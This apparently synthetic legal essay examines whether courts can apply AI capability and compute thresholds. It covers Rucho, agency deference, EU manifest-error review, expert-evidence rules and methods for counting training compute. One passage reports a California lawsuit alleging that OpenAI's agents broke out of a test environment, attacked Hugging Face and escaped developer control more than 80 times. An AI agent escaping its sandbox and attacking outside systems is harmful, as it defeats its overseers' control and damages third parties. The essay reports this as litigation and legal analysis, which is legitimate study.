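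The North Carolina plaintiffs used computer simulations to measure the effect. A program drew thousands of random maps that followed districting criteria such as compactness but ignored party. An expert then used precinct-level votes from past elections to work out how many seats each party would have won under each map. One expert drew 3,000 maps using the state's own criteria. Every map gave the Democrats at least one more seat than the real map did, and 77 per cent gave them three or four more. A second expert drew 24,518 maps using more generic criteria. Over 99 per cent gave the Democrats at least one more seat, and over 70 per cent gave them two or three more. The trial court concluded that 12 of the 13 districts were unconstitutional.

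The Supreme Court voted five to four to order the lower courts to dismiss both cases. Chief Justice John Roberts did not dispute the experts' arithmetic. He reasoned that the Constitution allows legislators to consider party advantage when they draw districts, so a court would have to decide how much was too much, and the Constitution provides no measure of that. A judge would first have to decide what makes a map fair, which might be more competitive districts, seats in proportion to votes, or respect for county lines, and Roberts thought that choice was political. He also asked whether, even with an agreed baseline, a map 20 per cent away from the median would be acceptable, or 40, or 60. He contrasted this with the equal-population rule, which he called "relatively easy to administer as a matter of math".

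U.S. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, replied that federal courts had already done what the majority called impossible and had largely converged on one test. The challengers had to prove that officials' main purpose was to entrench their own party, and that the map substantially diluted the other side's votes. The state could then try to offer a legitimate explanation. Courts judged the map against a baseline drawn from the state's own criteria, so no judge had to invent a fair map. Kagan concluded that North Carolina's map went too far because it was more skewed than any of the 3,000 alternatives.

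The experts could measure how far the map was from neutral, but the majority's main objection was that no law set a limit on how far a legislature could go. Roberts also objected to prediction. The trial court had required proof that one party's advantage was likely to persist in later elections, and he thought that such forecasts put judges on "unstable ground outside judicial expertise". He pointed out that Democrats lost a challenge to Indiana's districts in 1986 and gained seats there within months. They also lost *Vieth* in 2004, and two years later went from a 12–7 minority in Pennsylvania's delegation to an 11–8 majority. The lack of a legal limit was enough to defeat the claims, but forecasting was a separate problem, and it would remain one for a capability threshold that depends on what people might do with a model.

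Roberts suggested that anyone who wanted a remedy should get a standard written into law. Florida's constitution forbids any districting plan "drawn with the intent to favor or disfavor a political party", and the state's supreme court had relied on it to strike down a map in 2015. Roberts said that provisions like this could give state courts the guidance federal judges lacked. Kagan objected that the Florida provision was less exacting than the test federal courts had been using, and that Pennsylvania's supreme court had managed with a clause saying little more than that elections must be "free and equal".

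She was right that neither clause is precise, but Roberts seems to have cared more about who had made the choice. Florida's voters had decided that drawing a map to favour a party was unlawful, so a judge there could enforce their decision. The federal Constitution, as he read it, allowed some favouritism but did not specify how much.

A legislature can make the same kind of choice for AI. California's statute already fixes how much harm counts as a catastrophe, so no judge has to decide that, but it still requires a judgement about whether a risk is "material". Roberts wrote that common experience gives content to terms such as "substantial risk". That is plausible when a judge is deciding whether a driver endangered other people, but less so here, because few people have any experience of a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. The judge would have to rely on experts, but the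 legislature would have defined what they needed to prove.

### What makes a standard manageable

The Supreme Court has never defined "manageable", so Fallon extracted its criteria from the opinions. A standard has to be intelligible and have what he called analytical bite, meaning that it gives a competent person some way of sorting cases. The Court once tried to separate activities that affect interstate commerce directly from those that affect it indirectly, but gave up in the late 1930s because in many cases nobody could draw the distinction in a non-arbitrary way. Different courts should also reach consistent results under a standard, and they must be able to find the relevant facts and work out a remedy.

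The EU's courts don't apply this American doctrine, but the criteria are a useful check on the wording of the AI Act. "High-impact capabilities" does fairly well on intelligibility and bite, since the phrase calls for a comparison with the most advanced models and test scores are relevant to that comparison. The remedies are also clear, because the Act specifies fines. The phrase seems to do worse on consistency and fact-finding. Two courts that heard different experts could reach opposite conclusions about similar models, and it might be impossible to show that either was wrong.

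A standard that does badly on some criteria isn't necessarily unmanageable, since American courts regularly apply tests as loose as "the totality of the circumstances", for instance to decide whether someone freely consented to a police search. Fallon concluded that the justices weigh whether hearing a type of case would do more good than harm, and that this weighing is too open-ended to meet the Court's own requirement. Scalia came close to admitting as much in *Vieth*. He wrote that regular judicial involvement in districting was not worth the benefit, but accepted that courts might tolerate a modest degree of unmanageability to enforce a clear command, such as the ban on race discrimination.

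A vague rule also produces fewer cases if the people it governs stay well within its limits. Fallon cites Richard Pildes, who argued that politicians had learned to do this under the Court's vague limits on using race to draw districts. A handful of AI developers with large legal departments might do the same, although a developer trying to release the best model has a reason to go as close to the limit as it can.

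### The argument against capability thresholds

The argument against capability thresholds is that applying one requires judges to decide a question on which experts disagree, with no standard for choosing between them. Courts cannot hear a claim without a manageable standard, so they would have to dismiss these cases.

Whether judges must choose between experts depends on how a threshold is drafted, since a legislature could name the tests and the pass mark. Judges can have a legal standard even when they lack an agreed scientific method. The standard sets out what a party must prove, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In an ordinary civil penalty case, that is the government. A judge faced with two credible experts can therefore always decide the case, though perhaps wrongly. In *Rucho*, by contrast, perfect evidence about the maps would not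 have helped, because the majority thought that no law specified what the evidence had to show.

American courts have long decided cases like this. In the 1970s the federal government sued the Reserve Mining Company, which was dumping about 67,000 tons of rock waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and several towns took their drinking water from the lake. The statute covered pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", but scientists could not say whether swallowing the fibres caused cancer. In 1975 a federal appeals court nevertheless interpreted "endangering" to include potential harm and held that the company had to stop polluting the lake. Because nobody had proved actual harm, the court gave the company reasonable time to change its process instead of closing the plant at once.

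The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to extend the political question doctrine to statutory duties. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups argued that the commerce secretary had to certify that Japan was diminishing the effectiveness of international whaling limits, which would have triggered sanctions. The whalers' side called this a political question because it involved foreign relations. The Court replied that interpreting statutes was its job, even when the result had political overtones, and then ruled for the secretary. In 2010 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in a case about an American missile strike in Sudan that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to an alleged statutory violation. A majority of his court still dismissed that suit as a political question.

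The best counterexample is *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), a trial court decision. Members of Congress claimed that the president had broken the War Powers Resolution, a statute that starts a deadline for withdrawing American forces once they enter "hostilities". The two sides disagreed about whether military advisers in El Salvador had entered hostilities. The court held that Congress was the right body to investigate this, and that the fact-finding involved made the case unsuitable for a court. The appeals court affirmed. Difficulty of proof has therefore defeated a claim under a statute with a factual trigger much like a capability threshold. But the plaintiffs were legislators suing a president over a foreign conflict, and Congress could have acted by itself. An attorney general seeking a penalty from a company is in a very different position. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a dispute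 over a model that the armed forces use, where the government keeps the test results secret.

A developer also could not rely on the federal doctrine alone, because it does not bind state courts, where state attorneys general would normally enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state court can adopt a similar doctrine, as North Carolina's supreme court did in 2023 when it overturned its own decision from the year before and held that judges could not decide partisan gerrymandering claims under the state constitution. But that ruling concerned general constitutional phrases, not a statute that lists a company's duties.

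English judges borrowed the idea in *Buttes Gas v Hammer* (1982), a dispute between two American oil companies over seabed rights near a Gulf island claimed by more than one state. Lord Wilberforce said that there were no "judicial or manageable standards" for judging how those states had behaved. The UK Supreme Court took a narrower view of when courts may refuse to decide a case in *Shergill v Khaira* (2014). Control of several Sikh temples depended partly on whether a man was the rightful successor to a holy leader, and the Court of Appeal had stopped the case for that reason. The Supreme Court let it continue because judges must decide even a question they would normally avoid if someone's legal rights depend on the answer. Under this reasoning, an English court could not refuse to decide what a model can do if a statute made a developer's liability depend on it.

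### Two climate cases

Judges have held back in some cases that combined science with high stakes, and the two best-known examples concern climate change. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and some land trusts sued five large power companies under federal common law, which federal judges make. They argued that the companies' carbon dioxide emissions were a public nuisance, and asked the court to cap them and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. The trial court dismissed the suit as a political question, but the appeals court revived it. The Supreme Court split four to four on whether courts could hear the case, which left the appeals court's decision on that point standing.

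All eight participating justices then ruled against the states on a different ground, that Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of limiting these emissions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges lack an agency's scientific, economic and technological resources, and cannot commission studies or convene groups of experts. The Court treated technical difficulty as a reason to let the agency set the limits. The states had asked judges to invent an emissions cap, whereas a court hearing a penalty case under an AI statute would apply a limit that the legislature had already written. The decision would be a bigger obstacle to someone who asked federal judges to set safety limits for AI after Congress had given an agency that task.

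In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people argued that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. A federal appeals court accepted that they had enough evidence of harm, and of the government's contribution to it, to go to trial. It still dismissed the case by two votes to one, because the plaintiffs wanted the court to order the government to plan how to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down carbon dioxide. That order would have required judges to supervise national energy policy for decades, and the majority cited *Rucho* to explain why courts could not do this.

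The obstacle in *Juliana* was the remedy, not the science. A fine for failing to publish a safety framework does not raise that problem. A court order telling a developer to make its model acceptably safe would come closer to that problem, since the judge would have to keep deciding whether the developer had done enough. Attorneys general seeking court orders would do better to ask for specific steps that a court can check, such as running a named test or keeping the model's weights on secured machines.

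### What a developer could argue instead

The more practical worry is administrability, or how cheaply and consistently officials and courts can apply a rule. Fallon distinguishes judicial manageability from how easily people other than judges, such as police officers, can use a rule. A rule can be manageable and still cost too much to apply. If proving a single capability took two years of expert testimony, a court could reach a verdict, but an attorney general with a small staff might never bring a second case. A developer cannot ask a court to strike down a law for this reason and can only try to persuade legislators, who may well listen.

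Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts can strike down a penal law for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with previous violent felonies. That part counted as violent any felony that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", and judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court added that it did not doubt that laws are constitutional when they apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

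A capability threshold lies between these. Testers can examine a real model, but the catastrophe is hypothetical. Courts are also more forgiving of economic regulation with civil penalties, reasoning that companies can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means. The California law has civil penalties and makes large developers write their own capability thresholds, so a company could hardly complain that it had no notice of them. It would have a better argument if the state penalised it for misjudging whether a risk was "material" after a careful assessment.

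xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already tried a vagueness argument. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a model, and xAI sued in December 2025. It told the court that the law was too vague and forced it to share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The phrases it attacked were "high-level summary" and "dataset". In early March 2026 the judge refused to block the law while the case continued. As AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* describes the order, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" clearly in its own complaint, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already complied. AB 2013 is not a capability rule, but the reasoning could carry over. If most developers manage to apply a phrase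 such as "catastrophic risk" in their published frameworks, it will be harder for one of them to call it meaningless.

xAI has also challenged a law that is closer to a capability rule. Minnesota lets officials fine companies whose technology enables people to create AI-generated nude images of real people. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI sued five days before that. On 4 September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend it. He found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" in the state's favour, and that xAI's wait of nearly three months before suing suggested that it did not really fear irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The capability involved is unusually easy to prove, because an investigator can type a request and look at the picture. Nobody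 can safely prove in the same way that a model would help someone to make a pathogen.

A lawsuit can also delay a law without a ruling on the merits. xAI challenged Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in April 2026, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement after xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the deadlines (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

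Limits on delegation are a weaker ground for challenging these rules. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its rulemaking, but the Supreme Court last struck down statutes for lacking one in 1935. In 2001 it upheld an instruction to set air-quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", which is vaguer than most capability thresholds. Some states have stricter versions of the doctrine, but the three state legislatures have kept the power to change the compute threshold.

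The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but the EU's treaties allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law. A developer brought under the Act by a new threshold might argue that the choice of which models to cover is an essential element. That argument looks weak, because the legislators wrote the underlying test of high-impact capabilities into the Act and told the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art.

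A developer challenging these laws in the United States probably has its best chance with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Most of the duties in the three state laws are to publish or report something. In the AB 2013 case, the court thought that the required summaries were commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models, and the state can regulate commercial speech more easily (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the order). xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling from the appeals court later in 2026. If xAI wins, other developers could use the decision against the duty to publish a safety framework, without disputing anything about what their models can do.

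## How courts review technical findings by agencies and experts

If a developer disputes what its model can do, a court may hear credible experts on both sides. When an agency has already examined the question, judges usually avoid choosing between the experts and instead ask whether the agency reached its finding reasonably, which they can often check by reading its records and explanation. Under this approach, called deference, a court accepts another body's finding unless it is clearly unreasonable. American federal judges and the EU's courts both defer on technical questions, though they describe the test differently. When a state attorney general sues a developer directly, there is no agency finding to review, so the judge or jury has to weigh the experts.

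### An assumption about nuclear waste

In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of radioactive waste whenever it licensed a power plant, although nobody had built a permanent store for that waste. The commission wrote a table of the effects of fuelling a typical reactor for a year and told its licensing boards to use it in every case. The table assumed that buried waste would have no long-term effects, because the commission expected engineers to find a suitable site in a bed of salt, several hundred metres underground, that would not leak once sealed.

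A federal appeals court struck the table down because the regulator admitted that the zero was uncertain but did not let licensing boards take the uncertainty into account. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) noted that the zero served a limited purpose. She also noted that the regulator had offset it elsewhere in the table by assuming, pessimistically, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the storage site was sealed. She added that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

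The regulator had earned some of this deference by disclosing what could go wrong. It had explained that water might get into the store through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, and why it thought each unlikely. Its staff had also modelled how contaminated water would flow. O'Connor treated this disclosure as a legal duty, so an agency that hid its doubts would have had a weaker case.

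In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), nobody seriously challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's view that a permanent store for nuclear waste would probably not leak. The parties disagreed over whether each licensing board should consider the chance that the Commission was wrong. Lawyers nevertheless often cite the Supreme Court's passage about the "frontiers of science" as if the Court had settled a scientific dispute. The United States still has no permanent store for its power plants' spent fuel, so nobody has tested the Commission's prediction.

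Eighteen days later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court set aside the highway safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency had dropped the rule because it expected carmakers to fit belts that drivers would detach. The Court ruled against the agency without working out how many lives airbags would save, because the agency's failure to consider requiring airbags alone was enough to invalidate its decision.

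### Statutory meaning after *Loper Bright*

From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine also required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a challenge by fishing companies to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law. The Court left in place the Act's requirement that courts review an agency's fact-finding and policymaking deferentially.

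Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion in a statute. One of the Court's examples is a law requiring companies to tell the nuclear regulator about any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", which the law leaves the regulator to define. Congress could let an AI agency define "dangerous capability" in the same way. Judges would then check that the definition stayed within the power Congress had granted and that the agency had good reasons for it. If Congress used the phrase without letting the agency define it, judges would have to decide for themselves what it meant.

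The law is less clear when an agency applies a legal term to particular facts. In the 1940s the Supreme Court deferred to agencies on whether a railway was a "producer" of coal and whether newsboys were "employees". In *Loper Bright* the majority described those decisions as limited to determinations bound up with facts, and noted that the Court had not followed them consistently. To find that a model has a "dangerous capability", an agency must both interpret the phrase and judge test results. A developer would do better to present its dispute as one about the meaning of the phrase, because the judge would then owe the agency no deference.

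The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) separated legal questions from technical ones in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah. Federal law requires a "detailed" report on a project's environmental effects, and the railway's report ran to more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the report neglected the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would bring. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges decide what "detailed" means, while the agency mostly decides whether a particular report has enough detail. When reviewing the agency's decision on that second question, a court asks only whether it was "reasonable and reasonably explained".

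A developer fighting an order to restrict its model could argue that *Seven County* doesn't help the agency much. The justices stressed that the environmental review law is purely procedural, unlike laws such as the Clean Air Act, which limit what an agency can finally decide. A Columbia Law School blog post, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), left open whether the Court had clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, saw a conflict between the Court's growing hostility to agencies and its consistently narrow reading of this law. If he is right, the justices may defer less to an agency that wants to restrict a company.

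A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how courts and agencies divide the work in a case about an AI model. Anthropic would not let the department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the department excluded the company from its supply chain. The statute it used covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority interpreted "manipulate" for itself and decided that training restrictions into a model counted as manipulation even without a bad motive.

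The majority was much more accepting on the facts. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that using Claude posed a security risk, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A judge hearing the evidence afresh might have asked how likely such an update was.

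The dissenting judge thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic under a different statute, partly because that statute's definition of supply chain risk requires "an adversary". So the outcome depended more on the meaning of a few words than on any test of Claude. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling. Judges tend to defer especially to the government on national security, so the case is a poor guide to how they would treat an ordinary safety regulator.

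### Manifest error in the EU

When the European Commission makes a complex technical assessment, the EU's courts look for a "manifest error". Judges check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that the Commission considered everything relevant, and that the evidence can support the conclusion. They must not replace the Commission's assessment with their own.

The Court of Justice showed how fine this distinction can be in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, toys and medicines. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency agreed to a weaker version of the proposal, and in 2019 the Commission classified certain fine powders of the pigment as suspected carcinogens. Manufacturers and other companies sued.

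The case depended on an experiment in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing titanium dioxide powder. If the rats had inhaled so much that their lungs could no longer clear it, the tumours would be weak evidence about the effects of the pigment itself. The committee used the standard density of titanium dioxide to calculate how full the lungs were. But very small particles clump together with gaps between them, so the powder takes up more room than that density implies, and the lungs may have been fuller than the committee calculated.

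The General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that the General Court had nevertheless gone too far by judging whether the committee's density figure was appropriate, which required a scientific assessment. Judges could, however, find that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account.

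This distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Judges can fault a committee for ignoring clumping only if they already believe that clumping matters, which is a scientific judgement, though an easy one here. The ruling still leaves the scientists to choose a better density, which is the difficult part.

The same reasoning could apply to a test of an AI model. Suppose the Commission found a model dangerous because it scored well on a set of virology problems, and ignored the developer's evidence that the answers had leaked into the training data. The General Court could annul the decision for that omission. It would be much less likely to intervene if the Commission had examined the leak and explained why the score was still evidence of danger. The Commission would also be responsible for its advisers' mistakes. In the titanium dioxide case, it made the same error as the committee because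 it relied on the committee's opinion, according to a law firm's note published by Chambers.

The Commission can act while the science is unsettled, and EU institutions may depart from their own scientists' advice. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although its scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, lost its challenge in 2002. The court held that the institutions could take precautions before anyone had proved the danger, but that they had to justify a departure from the committee's advice with reasons of comparable scientific quality.

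Judges have more freedom over fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a general-purpose AI provider. They can decide for themselves how much a company should pay, but this is a narrower power than reassessing what its model can do.

### When there is no agency finding

Under SB 53, California's attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty. The attorney general is then a party to the case, and the judge owes no deference to the views of the office's staff, even if they have studied the model for months. The state has to prove a violation on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

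It isn't certain whether a judge or a jury would decide a civil penalty case under SB 53. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law. A developer could argue that this ruling doesn't apply to SB 53 because its duties are more specific.

The judge decides which experts may testify before anyone weighs their testimony. Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), under which the judge considers whether other people can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it. The judge doesn't have to agree with the expert's conclusion to allow the testimony.

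California's leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants sued the university over a botched clinical trial, and its expert estimated lost profits of between $220 million and more than $1 billion. The company's best annual profit had been about $101,000. The expert assumed that the company would have grown like the industry's leaders because its implant was similarly innovative. The state's supreme court agreed that the trial judge could exclude this testimony as speculation. It also warned judges not to use this power to choose between competing expert opinions, so an expert with sound reasons could testify even if the judge found the other side more convincing.

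The exclusion rules could matter a great deal for capability evaluations, many of which are only a few years old. California has a separate test for new scientific techniques, which requires general acceptance by the relevant specialists. New York and Illinois also use general acceptance as their main test for new scientific evidence. If a state relied on a new method for predicting whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, a judge might exclude the evidence because experts disagreed about the method. An attorney general would be safer with simpler evidence, such as a log of what the model did, and with experts who used established methods.

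Judges can also appoint their own experts, although they seldom do. In 1996 the federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that they had found no convincing link between the implants and the diseases plaintiffs blamed on them. Such a panel can keep a judge from having to rely entirely on experts paid by the parties. But the judge must still decide how much weight to give the panel's findings, and whoever chooses its members may influence those findings.

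California's suit against OpenAI will involve court review of technical findings. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta sued for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim requires a compute or capability threshold.

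California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and wants penalties and court-ordered changes, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI says Attorney General Rob Bonta is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Hugging Face break-in will be easier to prove than a prediction, because OpenAI has acknowledged it and published technical reports. The experts are more likely to disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate and how likely another incident is.

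### One disagreement in three courts

Suppose the developer of the model discussed earlier ran the test in which it solved 40 per cent of a set of virology problems. The enforcer's testers give the model better tools and more attempts, and it solves 65 per cent. Both sides accept both scores. The enforcer's expert concludes that the model would give real help to a novice making a biological weapon, but the developer's expert thinks the novice would still fail at the laboratory work. Other qualified specialists are evenly split between the two views.

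For the American agency, suppose also that Congress had passed a law letting it order safeguards on any model that gives such help. In California, suppose the developer's published framework promised those safeguards for any such model, but the developer released the model without them.

| | US agency order | European Commission order | California penalty suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the model gives real help | The agency | The Commission | A judge or jury |
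| What the court asks | Whether the agency's finding was reasonable and reasonably explained | Whether the Commission made a manifest error | Whether real help is more likely than not |
| Who has to persuade the court | The developer | The developer | The attorney general |
| Likely result if the experts split evenly | The order stands | The order stands | The state loses |

The American agency would probably win if it had dealt with the developer's best evidence. It would have to explain, for instance, why it relied on the 65 per cent score when few novices could get as much out of the model as its testers did. But the judge would decide afresh what "real help" means in the statute. The agency might also lose deference if it wanted to impose a fine. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the federal securities regulator must seek penalties for fraud before a jury, and companies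 are trying to extend that ruling to other agencies.

The wording of the AI Act also helps the Commission. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that the concern was serious and had evidence behind it, but not that the model would probably help a novice. An even split among specialists might be enough. The developer could challenge the order in the General Court, but would have to comply in the meantime unless the judges suspended it. A developer contesting whether the Act covers its model at all would bear more of the burden of proof.

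In California, the state loses on the same evidence unless it persuades the judge or jury that its expert is right. If the judge put the chance that the model gives real help at 45 per cent, the state would lose. An agency that had put the chance at 60 per cent would probably keep its order, because specialists could reasonably hold either view. Another California judge might hear the same witnesses, put the chance at 55 per cent and impose a penalty. On appeal, the state's higher courts would generally accept either judge's finding if substantial evidence supported it, much as a federal court defers to an agency.

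One test in SB 53 is closer to the one courts apply to agency findings, but it favours the developer. The statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer had publicly described the model as too weak to help a novice, the judge would ask whether the company could reasonably have believed that. With specialists evenly split, it probably could have.

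### Whether deference only hides the judgement

The objection that deference hides the contested judgement without removing it is largely right. Someone at the agency still has to decide whether the model would help a novice, and a court that calls this decision "reasonable" makes it look more settled than it is. An agency that decides case by case also lacks the advantage of a fixed rule such as a speed limit, because it needs virologists for every disputed model, and those virologists will disagree too.

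Deference also applies whether an agency finds a risk or finds none. In *Baltimore Gas*, the court upheld an assumption that buried waste would do no harm. On the evidence in the example, one administration could order safeguards, the next could withdraw them, and a court might uphold both decisions if each came with good reasons. An agency under political pressure, or too close to the companies it regulates, could present a preference as a technical finding. The agency's finding also includes a value choice about how much evidence is enough to act on. Legislators can make that choice themselves by writing the required degree of proof into the statute, as the EU did with its "serious and substantiated concern".

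It matters whether an agency or a trial judge makes the technical judgement. An agency can test the model itself, publish its reasoning for others to criticize, and change its mind when a better test appears. A trial judge relies on what the parties present, decides once, and may never hear another case about AI. Judges reviewing an agency's decision can also catch some failures without resolving the scientific dispute, such as when the agency ignored an alternative or a source of error. They are much less likely to catch an agency that considered everything and still got the answer wrong.

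This doesn't help a state attorney general under the current laws. California, New York and Illinois all rely on penalty suits, so if a case depends on what a model can do, the state has to win the argument between experts in court.

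## Counting the computation used to train a model

In a penalty suit over a compute threshold, an attorney general has to prove how much compute the developer used to train the model, which should be much easier than proving what the model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can calculate this figure simply and at little cost, and can estimate it before training starts. They add that outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. They also expect the threshold to be hard to dodge, because a model trained with less compute is generally weaker.

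Heim and Koessler acknowledged that there is no standard method of counting, and that this could be a problem for regulation. They thought the details were not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold every year, which would soon outweigh a difference of 20 or 30 per cent between two methods. This is reassuring for the industry as a whole, but the choice of method still matters to a developer whose model is close to the threshold now.

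### Two ways to count

A developer can count from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), the most operations each chip can do in a second (H), and the share of that peak the chips actually reached (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The share is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

The developer can also count from the model's design. It multiplies the number of active parameters (P) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processed in training (D), and then by six:

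C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include examples of both methods, with the models' names removed. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations when counted from the design. Training another took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumed that the chips reached half their peak and calculated a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

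Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses 500 billion per token, a developer that put the larger number into the formula would overstate its compute fourfold. The Commission offers the simple formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other neural networks, it tells developers to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which gives about the same result as counting only active parameters.

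The weakness of the hardware method is that it relies on an assumed share of the chips' peak performance. In another of the Commission's examples, an image generator was trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 50 per cent of peak, the total is about 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just over the 10^23 threshold that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. At 46 per cent, it would be just under.

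### A training run close to the line

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. At full peak, the run would use 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the chips averaged 30 per cent of their peak, the run used 9.3 × 10^25, which is under the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. If they averaged 35 per cent, it used 1.09 × 10^26, which is over. If the developer did further training that added 10 per cent to the computation of the 30 per cent run, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26, which is also over.

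An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell which side of the threshold the model was on, but the developer could tell from its records. If the model has 500 billion active parameters, a run at 30 per cent of peak would have processed about 31 trillion tokens, and a run at 35 per cent about 36 trillion. Training software normally records how many tokens the model has processed. This dispute is more about measurement than prediction.

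The two methods agree only if they count the same operations, and they can differ when developers recalculate results to save memory. While a model makes its guesses, it produces intermediate results that the computer needs again when it adjusts the parameters. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time. A developer that recalculated everything would do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and only a hardware count would include the extra work. A run that used 1.09 × 10^26 operations on the chips would then come to only 8.2 × 10^25 by the formula. The Commission lets developers leave out this recalculation, but California's statute has no rule about it.

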